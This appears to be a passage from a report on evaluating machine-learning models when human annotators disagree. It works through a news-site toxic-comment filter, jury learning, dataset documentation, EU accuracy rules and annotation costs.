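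The rule for combining attempts also favors some users' needs over others'. Ansari and colleagues gave each model four tries per question. On the corrected questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 78.7% of attempts but got 91.4% of the questions right at least once. A researcher who can quickly recognize a correct answer may care about how often the model is right at least once, but someone who asks a medical question once and acts on the reply needs to know how often a single attempt is right.

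A stricter rule gives credit only when a model answers correctly every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Small error rates add up quickly under this rule. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, will get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time. The stricter score is more informative for a company that runs the same task thousands of times a day without checking the results.

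## What would more careful evaluation require, and what would it cost?

Most of the criticisms so far suggest something an evaluator could do differently. These changes form a seven-step procedure when arranged in the order the choices come up. Balayn and Bozzon (2019) made an early list of this kind in *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference*, using toxic comments as their test case.

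For most steps, there is good evidence that the choice changes a model's score. Finding out whether following the step also leads to better models would require comparing teams that follow it with teams that don't.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| State the decision and whom it affects | Argument only |
| Justify the outcome the labels record | Strong: training a hospital score on illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of its top group |
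| Choose and describe the annotators | Strong for choosing: safety experts and the public disagreed about 34% of chatbot conversations. Weak for describing |
| Keep individual labels | Strong: a toxicity model that looked nearly perfect against majority labels had an AUC of only 0.73 against individuals' labels |
| Score against more than one ground truth | Strong: the best crack detector changed with the rule for combining annotators' marks |
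| Report errors by group and at stated costs | Strong for reporting them, as with COMPAS. Letting affected people set the costs is a proposal |
| State where the result stops applying | Strong evidence of the problem, such as the 47% drop on new MRI scans. The remedy is a proposal |

### A comment filter, step by step

Suppose a news site wants to test a filter that hides toxic comments until a moderator has looked at them. Whether the filter hides a comment affects the person who wrote it, anyone it insults, other readers and the moderators. If the filter banned accounts instead, a false alarm would do far more harm, so the same test score would be less reassuring.

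The site's operators could record whether a comment breaks the site's rules or whether it would drive readers away. Past removals would be the cheapest labels because the site already has them, but they only show which rules the moderators enforced. The operators want people to keep talking, so they ask annotators whether a comment would make them leave the discussion.

The Jigsaw dataset of 100,000 Wikipedia comments used a similar definition, and Balayn and Bozzon found that annotators still had to guess. Ten people rated the comment "Shush sweetie, the adults are talking." Five put it on the toxic side of the scale, three in the middle and two on the healthy side. None of them could see who was talking to whom. The news site can avoid some of this confusion by showing annotators the whole thread.

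A more careful evaluation of a comment filter would recruit two panels, one of general readers and one of readers who often receive abuse, and ask 12 people from each to judge every comment. It would also ask annotators about their backgrounds at the start. Balayn and Bozzon warn that these details are hard to add later, because a project may no longer be able to identify its crowd workers. The Jigsaw annotators included 1,862 people aged 18 to 30 but only 30 over 60, too few to show how well a filter serves older readers.

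### A pilot before the full dataset

Because readers disagree about toxicity, no filter can match all of them. The site can find out how close a filter could get before it pays for a full dataset. It picks 200 comments at random and has 12 general readers judge each one. As before, the ceiling on accuracy is the score of a filter that always sides with the majority. If a share $p_i$ of readers would call comment $i$ toxic, that score is

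$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(p_i,\,1-p_i).$$

Suppose 70% of comments look toxic to 2% of readers, 20% look toxic to 30%, and the remaining 10% look toxic to 90%. The accuracy ceiling is then 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 91.6%. With 200 comments, sampling error is about two points either way.

If the filter already agrees with readers in the pilot 88% of the time, a better one could gain only three or four points, so the site would do better to sharpen the definition or decide whose view should count than to buy more training data. If agreement is only 75%, a large dataset may be worth the money.

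Small panels make the ceiling look too high. When a comment divides readers evenly, the true ceiling is 50%, but a panel of 12 usually splits unevenly, and its larger side averages 61%. The site can correct for this by checking the majority view of 11 readers against the twelfth, then repeating this for each reader. The resulting estimate is slightly too low, because the majority of 11 sometimes differs from the majority of all readers. If some readers also judge the same comments again a few weeks later, the site can use the disagreement deconvolution described earlier to remove their slips.

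### The short report and the longer one

The site then tests the filter on 2,000 comments, of which it hides 190. A one-line report would read "94.5% accurate". That figure comes from the majority label of the general readers, who found 200 comments toxic, so a filter that hid nothing would score 90%. The longer report gives three sets of results for the same 190 flags:

| | Site's moderators | General readers | Frequently abused readers |
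|---|---|---|---|
| Comments they consider toxic | 160 | 200 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 95.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Precision | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Recall | 81% | 70% | 50% |

The three accuracy figures are close together, but the filter misses half of what frequently abused readers consider toxic.

The news site also keeps every individual label. After removing spammers from the Jigsaw data, Balayn and Bozzon found that only 10.5% of annotators always agreed with the majority. If the false alarms on the news site all fall on comments that split readers 30 to 70, the filter agrees with an individual general reader 88.2% of the time, when the highest possible rate is 91.6%.

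The next part of the report breaks down the errors by group. General readers consider 1,800 comments harmless, and 90 of those are in African American English. The filter hides 9 of the 90, or 10%, compared with 2.4% of the other harmless comments. With so few comments in the dialect, the true rate could be from about 5% to 18%. To reduce the margin of error to three percentage points, the site would need about 380 harmless comments in the dialect, which means collecting roughly 8,500 comments at random. It would be cheaper to seek out comments in the dialect and adjust the overall score for the extra ones.

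The way annotators are grouped can change which model looks fairer. Balayn and Bozzon compared a model trained on majority labels with one that also used annotators' age, gender and education. They measured how evenly each model performed across groups, with 1 meaning perfectly even. Across demographic groups, the majority-trained model was more even (0.94 versus 0.72). When they grouped annotators by how often each disagreed with the majority, the other model was slightly more even (0.96 versus 0.93), a result that a fairness audit using only demographic groups would have missed.

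The site must also decide whether to lower the filter's threshold, which would hide another 90 comments. The moderators consider 15 of them toxic, general readers 30 and frequently abused readers 60. By the general readers' labels, the change would stop 30 toxic comments and wrongly hide 60 harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if missing a toxic comment is more than twice as bad as hiding a harmless one. By the moderators' labels, missing a toxic comment would have to be more than five times as bad, and by the frequently abused readers' labels, more than half as bad. Net benefit measures this same trade-off. The filter's overall accuracy of 94.5% is not enough information to make the decision.

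The report ends with its limits. The result applies only to English comments on news articles from one month, with the thread visible and the current rules in force. The site should repeat the test if it adds a language, changes its rules or starts using the filter to ban people.

### Jury learning

Even with the longer report, the site still has conflicting labels and a filter that can give only one answer per comment. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose that the developer explicitly choose whose answers the filter should follow. The developer specifies the jury's makeup, a model predicts how each juror would rate the comment, and the filter follows their combined rating.

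The method needs a dataset that records who gave each label and something about each person. Gordon and colleagues used the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected, coded from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Somewhat like a film recommender, Gordon and colleagues' model predicts the rating an annotator would give a new comment, based on the comment's text, the annotator's identity and the groups the annotator belongs to.

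The developer then fills 12 seats with descriptions, such as "Black woman" or "conservative". The software draws 100 juries that fit, each with different annotators from the dataset. For a comment $x$, if $J_b$ is the $b$-th jury and $\hat{y}_j(x)$ is the predicted rating from juror $j$, the verdict is

$$V(x) = \operatorname*{median}_{b=1,\dots,100}\;\frac{1}{12}\sum_{j \in J_b}\hat{y}_j(x).$$

In the study, a comment counted as toxic if $V(x)$ was at least 1, the value for "slightly toxic". Taking the median keeps a few unusual juries from deciding the result. The software also shows how many of the 100 juries would have reached the opposite verdict.

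It can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision. Suppose the model predicts an average rating of 1.3 from women and 0.8 from men. A jury of six women and six men averages 1.05, so the comment is classified as toxic. With five women and seven men the average is 1.01, and with four women and eight men it is 0.97, so replacing two women with men reverses the decision.

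The jury model's predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 points on average. An ordinary classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, was off by 0.90, and a version of the jury model that used only annotators' group memberships was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from modeling individuals. The ordinary classifier was also much less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. The jury model's errors for these groups were 0.65 and 0.62.

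The researchers asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to compose a jury for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they could analyze had, on average, 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the original data. Using these juries instead of the ordinary classifier changed 13.6% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The comments whose verdict changed were more divisive, with pairs of annotators disagreeing about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the others.

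Some of the 13.6% may come from the two models' difference in accuracy rather than from who sat on the juries. In a separate test, both models predicted the average ratings of the same 550 groups of ten real annotators, and the jury model was off by 0.27 while the ordinary classifier was off by 0.41. The two models would therefore have disagreed on some comments even if the juries had matched the original data. Using the same model to compare the moderators' juries with a jury in the original data's proportions would isolate the effect of the jurors. The study didn't test whether any community preferred the changed decisions.

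### Who chooses the jury and the costs

Someone still has to choose the jurors, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could leave out a relevant group or pick racist jurors. The moderators mostly aimed for diverse juries with extra seats for the people the sample comments targeted. But the moderators were all under 35 and came from two platforms, so other people might well choose differently.

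If the jury depends on the topic, someone still has to choose the rule that assigns tweets to juries. In one of the researchers' examples, software gives six jury seats to women if a tweet contains "#metoo". An insult aimed at a woman in a tweet without the hashtag would go to the usual jury.

Gordon and colleagues suggest publishing the jury's make-up and a version of the tool that anyone can try, so that people can object to the choice of jurors. Publication would at least make that choice visible, which majority voting does not. They also worry that a platform could blame the jury for unpopular decisions, and argue that the organization using the classifier should remain accountable.

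Affected people could also help choose the metric. The news site could show commenters and frequently abused readers the effect of lowering the threshold, and ask how many harmless comments they would accept losing to stop one toxic one. The ovarian tumor study described earlier suggests that people can answer such questions, since clinicians named thresholds, though these ranged from 5% to 40%. The site would then need a rule for combining the answers, because a simple average would give the most influence to whichever group sent the most people. Gordon and colleagues cite a system called WeBuildAI, in which each stakeholder builds a model of their own beliefs and each model gets one vote. WeBuildAI shows that people can help design a decision rule, but choosing evaluation metrics this way is still mainly a proposal.

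### Does documentation change practice?

Gebru and colleagues' *Datasheets for Datasets* is the best-known template for recording how people made a dataset. It asks about the dataset's purpose, collection and limits. Cabitza and colleagues would add details about the annotators:

- how many there were, and their profession and experience
- what they received for the work
- which labels the project discarded, and why
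- how long the labeling took and, in fields such as medicine, under what conditions
- how far they agreed beyond chance, and how the project combined their labels.

Högberg and colleagues also want dataset makers to explain how other choices could have led to different results and to list the conditions a new setting must meet. On the news site, a later user would learn from these records that annotators saw whole threads and that one panel consisted of frequently abused readers.

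Documentation is useful, but the evidence that it changes practice is weak. Cabitza and colleagues say that datasheets and similar schemes only raise awareness. Högberg and colleagues (2026) found that the documentation for the standard version of ImageNet still lacks the detail users need to judge whether the dataset suits their needs. They propose adding questions about ground truth to the checklists conferences use to review papers. According to Xu and Jurgens, a 2024 overview of datasets with individual labels found that only a few reported anything about annotators' identities.

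### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning once in use, they must also limit the risk that its biased outputs will distort its later inputs.

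Article 15 doesn't specify who should supply the reference labels or how to settle disagreements, so a developer could meet its duty to declare accuracy while giving very little of the information in the longer report. Under the article, the Commission is meant to encourage better benchmarks and measurement methods. In guidance written before the Act's July 2026 amendment, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, listed a European standard on accuracy and robustness as still under development.

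These duties have not yet taken effect. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems built into products such as medical devices and toys have until August 2, 2028.

A comment filter probably falls outside the high-risk rules, but another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires social media platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) objects that the term is vague. Plain accuracy is a poor measure when toxic comments are rare, and the law doesn't specify the dataset or the ground truth. Platforms have had to use standard templates for their reports since July 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting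 by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports to use them from the EU's eight largest social media platforms and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight.

Some checks need no new labels. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, who work at Meta, propose one based on appeals. Suppose a platform removes $D$ posts and reverses $R$ of those removals on appeal. Each reversal is normally an admission that the removal was wrong. If the platform promised an error rate of at most $b$, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the reversals were not real admissions (restoring a post as a goodwill gesture, for instance), then it missed its target whenever

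$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{R}{D} > b.$$

If the platform promised at most 3% errors and reverses 47,000 of a million removals, it has missed the target unless it made more than 36% of those reversals for reasons other than admitting an error. This holds even if the users who appeal aren't typical, because errors that nobody appeals can only make the true rate higher.

The check costs almost nothing, but it measures mistakes by the platform's own rules, so it can't reveal that the rules themselves treat a group badly. Passing it proves little if few people appeal. The platform also has to commit to a target in advance, which the Digital Services Act doesn't require, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. They have not yet tried the method on real records.

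### Expense, privacy and group categories

Collecting three labels per comment would give the news site 6,000 labels and cost $600 at ten cents each. Two panels of 12 would produce 48,000 labels and cost $4,800, plus $240 for the pilot. A company can easily afford this for comments, but the same number of labels from physicians at $12.50 each would cost $600,000. Cabitza and colleagues say that a main drawback of their approach, especially in medicine, is that it needs several annotators.

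The site could save money by starting with four readers from a panel and adding eight more only if the first four disagree. With the mix of comments in the pilot, this would cut the number of labels by about half. But the first four readers would agree by chance on about a quarter of the comments that divide people 70 to 30, so the site would miss some of the minority views that the extra labels were supposed to record.

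Recording annotators' personal characteristics can also put their privacy at risk. Sexual orientation or religion may be useful for choosing a jury, but Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker could link the records to real people. Of the 11,262 annotators in their test data, only 54 were Hispanic conservative men, and adding age and education would leave only a few people in some categories. They recommend warning annotators about the risk and studying technical protections. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases. This gives some evaluators clearer permission to use such records, but annotators could still be identified from them.

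Another objection to recording annotators' demographic groups comes from Xu and Jurgens, who warn that models built around such groups can treat social categories as fixed and ignore differences within them. When a group has few annotators, the predictions may reflect stereotypes. Modeling individuals, as jury learning does, reduces this problem. Balayn and Bozzon instead group annotators by how often they disagree with the majority. This avoids demographic questions and so protects privacy, but it can't show whether the dissenters are mostly older people or mostly Muslims.

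If every team recruits its own panels and decides how heavily to weigh each kind of error, nobody can compare two published scores. Teams can avoid this by releasing the individual labels, because anyone can still calculate ordinary accuracy from them. Högberg and colleagues accept that testing against several ground truths costs more, and argue that evaluators should weigh this against the harm of overestimating a model and using it where it doesn't fit. More careful evaluation also produces more results to choose from, so developers have more reason to name their main measure before the test.

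### Valette's countercriticism

Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, objects that keeping annotators' labels does nothing for the annotators. They still do repetitive, solitary and badly paid production-line work, and those who label hate speech spend their days reading it. In Valette's view, perspectivism makes discrimination measurable but doesn't fight it, and the real ethical problem is how companies organize the work.

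Valette also argues that perspectivists mistake sincerity for truth. An annotator who is tired, hungry or worried may sincerely find a comment offensive, and the label then reflects the annotator more than the text. The objection is strong when other evidence could show that the annotator is wrong, as a biopsy can for a radiologist. It is weaker for the news site, which wants to know whether readers would leave, because a sincere reaction is close to what the site is trying to measure. But an annotator's reaction to their five-hundredth comment of the day is a poor guide to an ordinary reader's.

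Valette would rather replace much of this labeling with more skilled work. Researchers would build a collection of texts for a specific purpose, analyze its language with software, and label larger units. For hate speech, they might collect everything a habitual hater has posted instead of having annotators judge one hateful tweet after another. This would spare annotators some of the worst material, but someone would have to decide who counts as a habitual hater, and some of that person's posts would be harmless. The news site would also still have to decide about single comments.

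The criticism of working conditions applies to the site's budget whichever method it uses. At ten cents a label, an annotator who spends a minute reading the thread and thinking about it earns $6 an hour. Paying $15 an hour would raise the price of a label to 25 cents and the cost of the two panels from $4,800 to $12,000. If the site pays less and its annotators rush, some of the disagreement it records will come from haste.
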